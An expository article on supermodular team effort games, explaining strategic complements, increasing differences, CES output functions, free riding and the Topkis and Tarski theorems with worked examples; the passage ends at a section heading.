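# Supermodular team games: when complementary efforts produce several equilibria

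## What is a team effort game, and what does it mean for efforts to be complements?

A team effort game is a model of people who work on a joint project and decide separately how hard to work. Each member shares in what the team produces but bears the full cost of their own effort. Efforts are complements when one member's work is worth more the harder the others work, as with two halves of a program that does nothing until both run. With the same pay and technology, such a team can settle into either everyone working hard because the others do or everyone holding back because the others do.

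Economists study these situations with the theory of supermodular games. It shows that a team with complementary efforts and continuous payoffs has at least one equilibrium, and that if there are several, every member's effort is lowest in one of them and highest in another. Such a team may well have only one equilibrium, and much of the interest is in determining which teams have one and which have several.

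### The model

A team has n members. Member i chooses an effort eᵢ between 0, which means no work, and 1, which means full capacity. All members choose at the same time. The list of their choices, (e₁, …, eₙ), is an effort profile. The team produces an output worth F(e₁, …, eₙ), of which member i receives a fixed share θᵢ, and the effort costs that member cᵢ(eᵢ). The payoff is therefore

uᵢ = θᵢ·F(e₁, …, eₙ) − cᵢ(eᵢ).

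Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Collaborating with GenAI*, use this same payoff form for workers on a shared project, with a manager who keeps what remains after the workers' shares. Other models differ mainly in how members are paid. Weber (2026), in *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena*, gives each of two teammates a fixed bonus if their task succeeds. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023), in *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, give members equity in a project that either succeeds or fails, and let effort be any non-negative number. If F is the expected value of the project, a member's expected pay is still proportional to F under both schemes.

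A best reply is an effort that maximises a member's payoff given the efforts of the others. A member may have several best replies, and the theory relies mainly on the smallest and the largest. An equilibrium is an effort profile in which every member's effort is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing their own effort alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one member chooses at random between efforts. Even in equilibrium, the members might all do better if they changed their efforts together.

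### Higher and lower profiles

Saying that one equilibrium involves more effort than another requires an order on effort profiles. One profile is higher than another if no member's effort is lower and at least one member's is higher. For example, (0.5, 0.7) is higher than (0.5, 0.3), but (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.3) are not comparable because the first member works harder in one and the second member works harder in the other.

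The profiles (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.3) have a join and a meet, even though neither profile is at least as high as the other for both members. The join takes the larger effort for each member, giving (0.5, 0.7), and the meet takes the smaller, giving (0.2, 0.3). The join is the lowest profile that is at least as high as both, and the meet is the highest profile that is no higher than either. A set that contains the join and meet of every two of its elements is a lattice. It is a complete lattice if every subset, including infinite ones, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound within the set. The set of all profiles with efforts from 0 to 1 is a complete lattice.

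This depends on each member having a separate limit. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, give the pairs of numbers that add up to at most 1 as a simple example of a set that is not a lattice. Two members who had to divide one working day between them would face that set. They could choose (1, 0) or (0, 1), but not the join of the two, (1, 1).

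### Increasing differences

The formal version of "my effort is worth more when you work harder" is an inequality between four payoffs. Take two efforts for member i, a low one a and a higher one b. Take two lists of efforts for everybody else, L and H, where nobody works less in H than in L. The payoff has increasing differences if, for every such choice,

uᵢ(b, H) − uᵢ(a, H) ≥ uᵢ(b, L) − uᵢ(a, L).

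The left side is what member i gains by moving from a to b when the others work at H, and the right side is the gain from the same move when they work at L. The private cost of the move is the same in both cases, so it cancels and leaves a condition on output. Suppose that a member's share of output is worth e₁·e₂. Raising one's own effort from 0.2 to 0.4 then adds 0.02 if the partner's effort is 0.1, and 0.10 if it is 0.5. In Weber's example, an engineer and a colleague meet to go over a design, and the engineer's careful preparation pays off more if the colleague has prepared too.

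For smooth payoffs there is an equivalent condition in terms of derivatives, which is usually easier to use:

∂²uᵢ/∂eᵢ∂eⱼ ≥ 0 for every other member j.

Complementarity places no restriction on the second derivative of a member's payoff with respect to their own effort. The lecture notes *Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2024) show why this is convenient, using a partnership in which an employer supplies capital K and a worker supplies labour L. They split the output KᵅLᵝ equally, where α and β are positive and add up to less than 1, and each pays for their own input. Each input alone has diminishing returns, but the cross-derivative of each partner's payoff, ½αβKᵅ⁻¹Lᵝ⁻¹, is positive, so the inputs are complements.

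The inequality between payoffs also covers cases where the derivatives do not exist, such as when effort comes in whole steps or output depends on the weakest link, min(e₁, e₂). Raising one's own effort from 0.3 to 0.5 adds nothing to min(e₁, e₂) if the partner's effort is 0.2, but adds 0.2 if it is 0.6. The gain is larger when the partner's effort is higher, as the condition requires, even though the function has a kink.

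Efforts are strategic complements if a member's best reply rises, or at least does not fall, when the others raise their efforts. Increasing differences is a condition on payoffs that implies this behaviour, for both the smallest and the largest best reply, because an increase in effort that raises a member's payoff when the others work at L also raises it when they work at H. The converse is false, since best replies can rise even if the payoff inequality fails at some effort levels.

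### Supermodular games

A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for any two points x and y, its values at their join and meet add up to at least f(x) + f(y). Milgrom and Roberts call a game supermodular if four conditions hold for every player. The player's strategies form a complete lattice. The player's payoff has a finite upper bound and is continuous in a sense suited to ordered sets. The payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy, so the parts of that strategy complement one another. It also has increasing differences between the player's own strategy and the other players' strategies.

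When each player's effort is a single number, most of the conditions for a supermodular game hold automatically. The efforts from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice. The larger of any two efforts is their join and the smaller is their meet, so the supermodularity condition on a player's own strategy holds with equality. If output and costs are continuous, the only condition left to check is increasing differences.

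The condition on a player's own strategy matters when effort has several parts, such as hours spent on design and hours spent on testing. More design must not reduce the member's own return to testing. In an arms race in Milgrom and Roberts, the parts are the stocks of arms a country chooses for each period. Because rapid building is disproportionately expensive, a large stock in one period makes a large stock in the next more attractive. The model must specify what counts as a "higher" strategy, because the game is supermodular if strategies are ordered by the stock held in each period, but not if they are ordered by new investment.

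The theory began in operations research. Donald Topkis, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978), gave general conditions under which the solution to an optimisation problem rises with a parameter. In 1979 he introduced supermodular games and showed that their equilibria include a largest and a smallest. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), introduced the terms strategic complements and strategic substitutes to analyse how a firm's action in one market changes its competitors' strategies in another. In the same year, according to *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), Xavier Vives defined games of strategic complementarities directly by their best replies, requiring only that the smallest and largest best replies rise with the other players' strategies. Vives, in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*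 (1990), then worked out the existence and order of equilibria without the usual assumption that payoffs are quasiconcave, which means roughly that they have a single peak in a player's own action. Also in 1990, Milgrom and Roberts extended the results beyond pure equilibria to mixed ones, to the strategies that survive repeated removal of dominated strategies, and to a broad class of learning processes.

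### Spillovers are not complements

A colleague's hard work can affect a team member in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may make the member better off, which is a positive spillover, and it may make the member want to work harder, which is strategic complementarity. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988), a paper about unemployment, separates the two. It defines a game as having positive spillovers if a player's payoff rises with the others' actions, and strategic complementarity if the marginal return to the player's own action rises with the others' actions.

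Almost any team that shares its output has positive spillovers, because effort that raises output raises everyone's share. Complementarity requires more than this. In Cooper and John's joint production game, where members' taste for consumption is separate from their dislike of effort, the efforts must be complements in production. Even that may not be enough if members value extra consumption less when they already have plenty, but it is enough when payoffs are linear in money.

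Consider a team with spillovers and no complementarity. Two members pool their efforts on a task with diminishing returns. Write S for e₁ + e₂, let output be 2S − ½S², and let each member take half and pay a cost of ½eᵢ². Each payoff is

S − ¼S² − ½eᵢ².

A little more effort from the partner is worth 1 − ½S per unit, which is positive unless both already work at full capacity. The cross-derivative, however, is −½. Setting the derivative in one's own effort to zero gives the best reply (2 − eⱼ)/3, which falls from ⅔ when the partner is idle to ⅓ when the partner works flat out. Each member welcomes the other's work and responds to it by doing less. (If output were simply proportional to S, the best reply would not move at all. That counts as strategic complements only in the weak sense of a best reply that does not fall.)

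The only equilibrium has both members at ½, with a payoff of 0.625 each. If both chose ⅔, each would get about 0.667. They choose less because each member bears the full cost of their extra effort but gets only half of what it produces, with the other half going to the other member. In larger teams, each member's share is smaller still. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives an example with six members, who each get a sixth of the value their effort creates and end up at about 6 per cent of their maximum effort.

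This is the free-rider problem that Holmstrom (1982) made central to the economics of teams in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. In notes on that article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) gives a full proof that, under standard assumptions on output and cost, no rule that always divides the whole output among the members makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium. The reason is easiest to see for smooth rules. Each member would have to receive the full value of a small increase in output, but two or more members must divide that increase among themselves. The argument does not rely on complementarity. Free riding can leave a team with too little effort even if it has only one equilibrium, so it is a separate problem from ending up in a poor equilibrium when there are several.

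### A team with three equilibria

The second kind of trouble needs complements. Let two members produce 2·e₁·e₂ and split it equally, so that each receives e₁·e₂. Each also earns a bonus of 0.04 per unit of own effort, which comes from outside the team's output, and pays an effort cost of (1/3)eᵢ^(3/2). Member i's payoff is

uᵢ = e₁·e₂ + 0.04·eᵢ − (1/3)·eᵢ^(3/2).

This is the general model with the bonus subtracted from the private cost. The cross-derivative equals 1 everywhere, so the game is supermodular, and spillovers are positive whenever a member does any work.

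To find the best reply to a partner's effort e, differentiate with respect to eᵢ:

e + 0.04 − ½·√eᵢ.

The expression falls as eᵢ grows, so the payoff has a single peak. Setting it to zero gives √eᵢ = 0.08 + 2e, and squaring gives eᵢ = (0.08 + 2e)². Effort cannot exceed 1, and the formula reaches 1 when the partner's effort is 0.46. Beyond that point the member would like to do more than is possible and stays at full capacity. The best reply is thus

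min{1, (0.08 + 2e)²}.

| Partner's effort | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0064 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.0784 |
| 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.4624 |
| 0.46 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

An effort level is an equilibrium for both members when it is the best reply to itself. Below the cap, this means e = (0.08 + 2e)². Writing s for √e gives 2s² − s + 0.08 = 0, so s = 0.1 or 0.4, and e = 0.01 or 0.16. If the partner makes the full effort of 1, the formula gives 2.08², or about 4.33, which is above the cap. The best reply is therefore 1, so full effort by both members is also an equilibrium.

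No equilibrium has unequal efforts. If member 1 worked harder than member 2, member 2 would be replying to the higher effort with the lower one, which is impossible because the best reply never falls as the other member's effort rises. The team therefore has exactly three equilibria, with both efforts at 0.01, at 0.16 or at 1. Each member's payoff is about 0.0002 in the lowest, 0.011 in the middle and 0.707 in the highest.

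## When is a team effort game supermodular?

If each member's effort is a single number and payoffs are continuous, a team effort game is supermodular exactly when every member's payoff has increasing differences. When members receive fixed, positive shares of output, whether this condition holds depends only on the output function F.

### The cross-derivative test

The private cost of a move cancels out, as before, and a fixed positive share only scales the member's gain from extra output. Increasing differences then requires only that when a member moves from an effort a to a higher effort b, the extra output, F(b, others) − F(a, others), does not fall as the others work harder. The cost of effort can therefore be convex, concave or neither, and it can include a fixed cost that a member avoids only by doing no work.

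For smooth output functions there is a quick way to check this. Write Fᵢ for the derivative of F with respect to eᵢ, and Fᵢⱼ for the derivative of Fᵢ with respect to eⱼ. By Topkis's characterisation theorem, which Milgrom and Roberts state for twice continuously differentiable functions, F is supermodular if and only if Fᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every two different members at every effort profile. With two members, the reason is that the difference between the two gains is a double integral:

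[F(b, h) − F(a, h)] − [F(b, l) − F(a, l)] = ∫ₐᵇ ∫ₗʰ F₁₂(x, y) dy dx.

If F₁₂ is never negative, neither is the integral. If F₁₂ is negative at some point, then by continuity it is negative on a small rectangle around that point, so the inequality fails for the efforts at the rectangle's corners. In a larger team, one can raise the others' efforts one member at a time and add up the changes.

Complementarity between two members with fixed shares is always mutual, because Fᵢⱼ and Fⱼᵢ are equal. If a designer's work makes testing more productive, the tester's work also makes design more productive.

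### Products, totals and weakest links

Suppose three members produce e₁·e₂·e₃. Then F₁₂ = e₃, which is positive if the third member works and zero otherwise, so the product passes the test. A product of positive powers, such as the capital and labour partnership described earlier, also passes, whatever its returns to scale.

A team that pools its effort produces g(S), where S is the total. Every cross-derivative then equals g″(S), so the game is supermodular if g is convex and fails the test if g is strictly concave anywhere. With output S², for example, raising one's effort from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.16 to output if the partner's effort is 0.1, and 0.32 if it is 0.5. The free-riding example fails because its output, 2S − ½S², is strictly concave. In many projects, returns probably increase until total effort reaches a critical mass and then diminish. These projects also fail, because the inequality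 has to hold over the whole range of efforts.

The weakest-link function min(e₁, …, eₙ) has kinks, so it needs a direct check of the differences. Let m be the lowest effort among the other members. If member i moves from a to b, output rises by

- 0 if m is at most a,
- m − a if m is between a and b,
- b − a if m is at least b.

This gain never falls as m rises, and m never falls when another member works harder, so the game is supermodular. Cooper and John use this technology, which they take from Bryant. They note that their calculus does not directly apply because marginal products jump. The technology leads to a range of equilibria, discussed further under multiplicity.

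By contrast, the game is not supermodular if the team uses only its best attempt, max(e₁, e₂). Raising one member's effort from a to b adds b − a if the partner's effort is below a, and nothing if it is above b. The gain from extra effort therefore shrinks as the partner's effort rises.

### Constant elasticity of substitution

Products, totals and weakest links all belong to one family of output functions, or are limits of it:

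F = (Σ aᵢ·eᵢ^ρ)^(k/ρ),

where the weights aᵢ and the number k are positive and ρ is not zero. The number k measures returns to scale, since doubling every effort multiplies output by 2ᵏ. The number ρ measures how easily one member's effort can replace another's. For ρ below 1, the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

To find the cross-derivative, write T for the sum in brackets. Differentiating once gives

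Fᵢ = k·aᵢ·eᵢ^(ρ−1)·T^(k/ρ − 1).

Only T depends on eⱼ in this expression, and its derivative is ρ·aⱼ·eⱼ^(ρ−1). Multiplying the new factor (k/ρ − 1) by ρ gives k − ρ, so

Fᵢⱼ = k·(k − ρ)·aᵢ·aⱼ·(eᵢ·eⱼ)^(ρ−1)·T^(k/ρ − 2).

At positive efforts, every factor except k − ρ is positive. The game is therefore supermodular if k ≥ ρ and has strategic substitutes if k < ρ. Some derivatives do not exist at zero effort, but F is continuous there, so the inequality between output levels still holds.

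| ρ | How efforts combine | Supermodular if |
|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | weakest link, raised to the power k | k is any positive number |
| → 0 (weights adding up to 1) | product of powers | k is any positive number |
| ½ | partial substitutes | k ≥ ½ |
| 1 | weighted total | k ≥ 1 |
| → ∞ | best attempt, raised to the power k | never |

When ρ = ½ and both weights are 1, setting k = 1 gives output of (√e₁ + √e₂)², or e₁ + e₂ + 2√(e₁e₂), and the last term makes the efforts complements. With k = ½, output is √e₁ + √e₂, and neither member's effort affects the return to the other's. With k = ¼, the efforts are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is 2 in all three cases, so whether efforts are complements depends on how quickly returns to the whole team's effort diminish as well as on how easily members can replace one another.

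### Pay and utility that are not proportional to output

Diminishing returns can also come from the members' tastes. Suppose that a member values the team's output F at U(F), where U is increasing and concave, and subtracts the cost of effort separately. The payoff then has increasing differences if

U′·Fᵢⱼ + U″·Fᵢ·Fⱼ ≥ 0.

The first term is complementarity in production, and the second is the falling value of extra output to a member who already has plenty.

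In Cooper and John's input game, utility depends jointly on consumption and effort, so their expression has a third term, U₁₂·f₂. Here U₁₂ is the effect of a member's effort on the marginal utility of consumption, and f₂ is the marginal product of the others' effort. If tired people enjoy consumption less, this term is negative and weakens complementarity further. If preferences are separable, the term disappears, leaving the condition above.

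Complementarity can disappear at high effort even if it is present at low effort. With output e₁·e₂ and utility 1 − exp(−rF), the condition reduces to r·e₁·e₂ ≤ 1. For r = 2, it holds when both members work at 0.5 but fails when both work at 0.8. In the constant-elasticity family, the condition becomes

−F·U″/U′ ≤ 1 − ρ/k.

The left side is relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how concave utility is. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility, so only teams with ρ ≤ 0 satisfy the condition in that case. A product of powers is the borderline case, because its logarithm is a sum in which the efforts do not interact.

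Concave utility does not prevent the game from being supermodular if the project can only succeed or fail, as in the models of Weber and of Dasaratha and colleagues, and effort affects only the probability of success. A member's expected utility is then the utility of failure plus the probability of success times the difference between the utilities of success and failure. This is linear in the probability, so the cross-derivatives of the probability determine whether the game is supermodular.

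A bonus for reaching a target can turn efforts that are complements in production into substitutes. Suppose two members produce e₁·e₂, and each receives a bonus if output reaches 0.25, large enough to justify any effort. If the partner's effort is below 0.25, the target is out of reach and the best reply is 0. If it is exactly 0.25, the best reply is 1. As the partner's effort rises further, the best reply falls, to 0.5 when the partner's effort is 0.5 and to 0.25 when it is 1, the maximum, because the member needs less effort to secure the bonus.

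Pay that depends on relative performance needs its own check, because each member's pay then depends on a different function of the efforts. A bonus proportional to the gap between one's own effort and a colleague's is harmless, since its cross-derivative is zero. A contest is not. Suppose that two members share the benefits of e₁·e₂, worth that amount to each, and also compete for a prize W, which member i wins with probability eᵢ/(eᵢ + eⱼ). Member i's cross-derivative is

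1 + W·(eᵢ − eⱼ)/(eᵢ + eⱼ)³.

The contest strengthens the incentive to respond to more effort with more effort for the member who is ahead, and weakens it for the one who is behind. If member i works at 0.1 and the colleague at 0.2, the expression is negative for any prize above 0.27. At lower efforts in the same proportion, a smaller prize is enough to make it negative. *Comparative Statics with Never Increasing Correspondences* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2006) applies its results on falling best replies to a class of tournaments and to team projects with substitutable tasks.

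### Several tasks per member

If a member divides effort between tasks, the cost of effort matters again. It still drops out of the comparison between members, but not out of the condition on a member's own strategy. For a member who chooses x hours of design and y hours of testing, that condition is

θᵢ·Fₓᵧ − cₓᵧ ≥ 0,

where c is now the cost of the two tasks together. If an hour of testing is more tiring after a long day of design, cₓᵧ is positive and the condition may fail even though design and testing help each other in production.

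An example from Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, makes the consequence concrete. The objective is

3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

Let t be a colleague's effort, on a scale that can go above 1. Each extra unit of t raises the return to design by 3 and the return to testing by 1. However, the term (x + y)² gives the two tasks a cross-derivative of −2, so more of one lowers the return to the other. The best reply is x = (5t − 2)/6 for design and y = (4 − t)/6 for testing. When t rises from 1 to 1.6, design rises from 0.5 to 1 and testing falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the extra design lowers the return to testing by more than the colleague's effort raises it. In a variation, Sarver replaces (x + y)² with (x + y)ᵅ, where α is between 0 and 1, so that combining tasks saves effort. Both tasks then rise with t.

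If less testing counts as "higher", more design and less testing complement each other, but the colleague's effort lowers the return to less testing, so the game is still not supermodular. A member who always works a full day is easier to model, because they choose only the hours of design and spend the rest of the day testing. Increasing differences then requires only that the colleague's effort raise the return to design at least as much as the return to testing.

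The condition on a member's own strategy is sufficient for rising best replies but not necessary. Vives and Vravosinos describe a pricing game in which each firm sells several products and demand follows a standard (logit) model. A firm's profit is not supermodular in its own prices, yet its best replies rise with its competitors' prices.

### Weaker conditions on payoffs

Increasing differences compares the sizes of two gains, but a best reply depends only on which effort is better. The single-crossing property uses only this ranking. If a higher effort is at least as good as a lower one when the others work at L, it must still be at least as good when they work at H, and if it is strictly better at L, it must be strictly better at H. In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) based a general theory of when solutions rise on such ordinal conditions, which depend only on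 how a person ranks the options. For strategies with several parts, the theory also requires quasisupermodularity, the ordinal version of supermodularity.

*Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* (Sobel, 2019) considers payoffs of the form α·g(eᵢ)·(sum of the others' efforts) − C(eᵢ). Suppose effort is counterproductive over some range, so g falls there while the cost C keeps rising. Raising effort within that range always lowers the payoff, and lowers it more the harder the others work, so increasing differences fails. Single crossing still holds, because a move that is never worthwhile cannot go from worthwhile to not worthwhile as the others work harder.

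Interval dominance is weaker still. It requires single crossing only when the higher effort is at least as good, against L, as every effort between it and the lower one. Suppose efforts of 0, ½ and 1 give payoffs of 0, 2 and 1 against L, and 1, 3 and 0 against H. Full effort beats no effort against L but not against H, which violates single crossing. But ½ is better than full effort against L, so interval dominance does not require single crossing for that pair, and the best reply is ½ in both cases. Sobel shows that Milgrom and Roberts's main theorem on supermodular games still holds under interval dominance, but he calls this extension small and knows of no economic application in which it gives a new insight.

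Ordinal conditions are useful when effort has a monetary cost and a member's payoff is U(θᵢF − cᵢ). Any increasing U leaves the ranking of efforts unchanged, so if θᵢF − cᵢ has increasing differences, best replies rise however concave U is. The shape of U mattered in the earlier case because U applied to output alone and the cost was subtracted afterwards.

Vives and Vravosinos note that the weaker conditions have no equivalent of the cross-derivative test, which makes them harder to check, and that adding two payoffs that satisfy them can produce one that does not. Even a simple effort cost can do this. Suppose that moving from no effort to full effort brings a member 3 when the others work at L and 2 when they work at H. Both gains are positive, so single crossing holds for this comparison. After subtracting an effort cost of 2.5, the gains are 0.5 at L and −0.5 at H, so the member stops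 working when the others work harder. Sarver proves more generally that a payoff keeps the single-crossing property after the subtraction of p·eᵢ for every price p if and only if it had increasing differences to begin with. An analyst who does not know the cost of effort therefore needs increasing differences to reach a conclusion that holds at every cost.

Uncertainty causes the same difficulty, because expected utility is a weighted sum over possible outcomes. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, give a counterexample with the functions sin(s) + 2 and −2. The first is always positive and the second always negative, so each has the single-crossing property, but their sum, sin(s), changes sign repeatedly. They also find the exact condition under which every positively weighted sum keeps the property. Roughly, whenever one function is negative and the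 other positive, the negative one must not grow in absolute value relative to the positive one as s rises.

Quasisupermodularity is just as fragile. *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) points out that a function can lose it when an increasing function of one variable, such as the cost of a single task, is added or subtracted. The paper shows that, to compare just two situations, it is enough to find a quasisupermodular objective that lies between the two original ones. This means that any move to a higher choice that is worthwhile under the lower objective is also worthwhile under the middle one, and any that is worthwhile under the middle one is also worthwhile under the higher. This could help in comparing a member's choice of tasks under a penalty and under a bonus, with the objective under neither as the middle one.

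Yu (2024), in *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities*, proves that equilibria exist under several conditions weaker than quasisupermodularity and single crossing. There is little reason to use them for a team with fixed shares and one kind of effort, since the cross-derivatives of F are usually easy to compute.

### Reversing one member's order

Two-person games with strategic substitutes become supermodular if we reverse the order of one player's strategies. In a team, this means describing member 2 by slack, z₂ = 1 − e₂, instead of effort. This changes the sign of every cross-derivative between the two members from negative to positive.

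In the free-riding example, each member's best reply was (2 − eⱼ)/3. If we replace member 2's effort with slack, z₂ = 1 − e₂, member 1's best effort is (1 + z₂)/3 and member 2's best slack is (1 + e₁)/3. Each increases with the other member's variable, and they intersect at e₁ = z₂ = ½, the same equilibrium as before. The theory of supermodular games now applies, but a "higher" profile is one in which member 1 works more and member 2 works less. If there are several equilibria, member 1 works hardest and member 2 least in one extremal equilibrium, and the reverse in the other. With positive spillovers, each member prefers the equilibrium in which the other works hardest. Roy and Sabarwal show that, in the original order, no equilibrium of a game with falling best replies is higher than another.

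Reversing the order of some members' efforts does not make the game supermodular when three members are all substitutes for one another. Two substitutes become complements only if exactly one of them is reversed. Among three members, at least two are either both reversed or both not reversed, and those two remain substitutes. The method works for three members if two of them do not affect each other's incentives. Suppose that member 2 works with member 1 on one task and with member 3 on another, and that output is g(e₁ + e₂) + h(e₂ + e₃) with g and h concave. Reversing member 2 alone makes the game supermodular.

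Neary's note *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (October 2026) determines exactly when such a reversal is possible. Each player chooses between two actions, such as working and not working, and two players are linked in a network if either one's action affects the other's incentives. Relabelling some players' actions turns a game of substitutes into one of complements if and only if the network is bipartite, meaning that the players fall into two groups and every link runs between the groups. Equivalently, no closed loop has an odd number of links. Reversing the actions of everyone in one group then turns substitutes into complements across every link. The reversal also works with more than two actions, as long as each player's actions have a complete order from lowest to highest.

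Neary also proves that bipartite networks are exactly those on which every two-action game of substitutes has a pure equilibrium. Any other network contains an odd loop, which can be used to construct a game with no pure equilibrium. In the simplest case, three people each want to work exactly when the previous person in the loop does not. If the first works, the second does not, so the third does, and then the first wants to stop.

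A team with fixed, positive shares and continuous payoffs always has an equilibrium, even if all the efforts are substitutes. When member i alone changes effort, the sum F − Σ cⱼ/θⱼ changes by 1/θᵢ times the change in that member's payoff. At a profile where this sum is largest, no member can gain by changing only their own effort, so that profile is an equilibrium.

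## Why does a supermodular team game have a pure equilibrium?

A team with fixed, positive shares and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium because a single sum rises whenever any member gains by changing effort. When members value output differently or compete for a prize, there may be no such sum. Economists then use one of two more general arguments. The classical argument assumes that each member's payoff is continuous and never falls and then rises again as that member works harder. The argument from order assumes complementarity instead, and it works even if payoffs have several peaks or effort comes in whole steps.

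### The classical route

Glicksberg (1952) proved in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* that a game has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, if payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact. When a member chooses a single number, the set of possible efforts is compact if it is bounded and includes its limits, as the interval from 0 to 1 does.

The proof works with probability distributions over efforts. If two distributions are best replies, so is any blend of them, because the blend's expected payoff is a weighted average of theirs. The set of best replies is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. By continuity, if a sequence of profiles converges and best replies to them also converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limiting profile. Kakutani had shown that a map with these properties from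 a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point if the space has finitely many dimensions. The space of distributions over efforts from 0 to 1 has infinitely many, and Glicksberg extended the theorem to cover it.

The same argument does not work directly for efforts, because ½ may be a poor reply even when 0 and 1 are both best replies. The Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem therefore adds two conditions, which appear in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*. Strategy sets must be convex, and each payoff must be quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. For a single effort, quasi-concavity means that the efforts yielding at least any given payoff form an interval. The best replies then form an interval too, and the game has a pure equilibrium.

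These conditions do not require complementarity. The free-riding team, with payoffs S − ¼S² − ½eᵢ², satisfies them because each member's payoff is concave in their own effort, even though the efforts are substitutes.

### A team with no pure equilibrium

Compactness and continuity alone do not guarantee a pure equilibrium. For example, suppose an apprentice and an expert each decide whether to come in on Saturday. The apprentice wants to learn from the expert, and gains 1 if both come in or both stay at home but loses 1 otherwise. The expert works best undisturbed but wants the office occupied, and gains 1 if exactly one of them comes in but loses 1 otherwise.

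If both come in, the expert would rather stay at home. If only the apprentice comes in, the apprentice would rather stay at home too. If neither comes in, the expert would rather come in, and the apprentice would then want to follow. Somebody wants to change at every profile, so there is no pure equilibrium. This is matching pennies, and its only equilibrium is mixed, with each coming in with probability ½. Glicksberg's theorem applies because a set of two choices is compact and any payoff on it is continuous.

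Allowing part-days restores a pure equilibrium in some cases but not in others. Let the apprentice's choice x and the expert's choice y run from −1, for staying at home, to 1, for a full day. If the apprentice's payoff is xy and the expert's is −xy, each payoff is linear in the member's own choice, so the classical conditions hold, and half a day each is a pure equilibrium. If half-days are inefficient, so that the payoffs are xy + x² and −xy + y², they are still continuous but convex in the member's own choice. The best reply is then always to stay at home or work a full day, and there is again no pure equilibrium.

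This team also lacks complementarity. The apprentice has more incentive to come in when the expert does, but the expert has less incentive to come in when the apprentice does. Reversing the order of one member's choices flips the sign of both effects, so one of them is always negative.

### Topkis's monotonicity theorem

The order route begins by proving that best replies rise. Let L and H be two lists of the other members' efforts, with nobody working less in H than in L. Let p be a best reply to L and q a best reply to H, and suppose that p is larger than q, so that the member responds to more effort with less. Increasing differences, applied to the move from q up to p, gives

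uᵢ(p, H) − uᵢ(q, H) ≥ uᵢ(p, L) − uᵢ(q, L).

The right side cannot be negative, because p is a best reply to L. The left side cannot be positive, because q is a best reply to H. Both sides must therefore be zero, so p and q are equally good against L and against H, and each is a best reply to both L and H.

Let p be the largest best reply to L and q the largest best reply to H. If p were larger than q, then p would also be a best reply to H, which is impossible because q is the largest. The largest best reply therefore never falls as the others work harder. The smallest never falls either, since otherwise the smallest best reply to H would also be a best reply to L, and it would be lower than the smallest best reply to L.

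A member who is indifferent between several efforts may choose a lower one when the others work harder, so the result covers only the smallest and largest best replies. If the inequality is strict whenever somebody works more in H than in L, every best reply to H is at least as large as every best reply to L.

The proof uses no derivatives. The usual calculus method finds the slope of the best reply by differentiating the first-order condition, which gives

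−(∂²uᵢ/∂eᵢ∂eⱼ) / (∂²uᵢ/∂eᵢ²).

That formula requires a best reply strictly between 0 and 1 and a smooth payoff that is strictly concave near it. Topkis's theorem gives the same direction of change without these assumptions.

Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, proves the theorem for choices from any lattice. Let f(x, t) be a supermodular function of a choice x and a parameter t, such as the efforts of the other members. Suppose x is optimal before t rises and x′ is optimal afterwards. Then the join of x and x′ is also optimal afterwards, and their meet was also optimal before the rise. The join cannot give a higher value than x′ after the rise, and the meet cannot give a higher value than x before it. But supermodularity requires these values of the join and the meet to sum to at least as much as those of x′ and x, so the join must do exactly as well as x′ and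 the meet exactly as well as x.

For example, suppose that 6 hours of design and 2 of testing is an optimal plan for a member before a colleague starts working harder, and 5 hours of design and 4 of testing is optimal afterwards. If the theorem's conditions hold, 6 and 4 must also be optimal afterwards, and 5 and 2 must have been optimal before. The largest optimal plan therefore has at least as many hours for each task as it did before.

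### Tarski's fixed-point theorem

Tarski's theorem implies that a game with rising best replies has a pure equilibrium. By the theorem, any weakly increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and its fixed points include a lowest and a highest.

The proof is short for a function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Let A be the set of efforts e with f(e) ≥ e. A contains 0 because f(0) ≥ 0. Let s be the least upper bound of A.

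1. If e is in A, then e ≤ s, so f(s) ≥ f(e) ≥ e. This makes f(s) an upper bound of A, and since s is the least one, f(s) ≥ s.
2. Applying f to both sides of f(s) ≥ s gives f(f(s)) ≥ f(s), so f(s) is itself in A. It therefore cannot exceed s.

These steps give f(s) = s. Every fixed point belongs to A, so s is the highest fixed point. The same argument, applied to the greatest lower bound of the efforts with f(e) ≤ e, gives the lowest one.

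On a graph, f starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1. It could cross the diagonal without touching it only by jumping downward, which an increasing function cannot do, so f has a fixed point. By contrast, a function that equals 1 below ½ and 0 from ½ onward jumps down past the diagonal at ½ and has no fixed point.

The proof also works for effort profiles if "x ≥ y" means that no member's effort is lower in x than in y, because it uses only the order and the existence of least upper bounds, and a complete lattice has both.

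### The existence theorem

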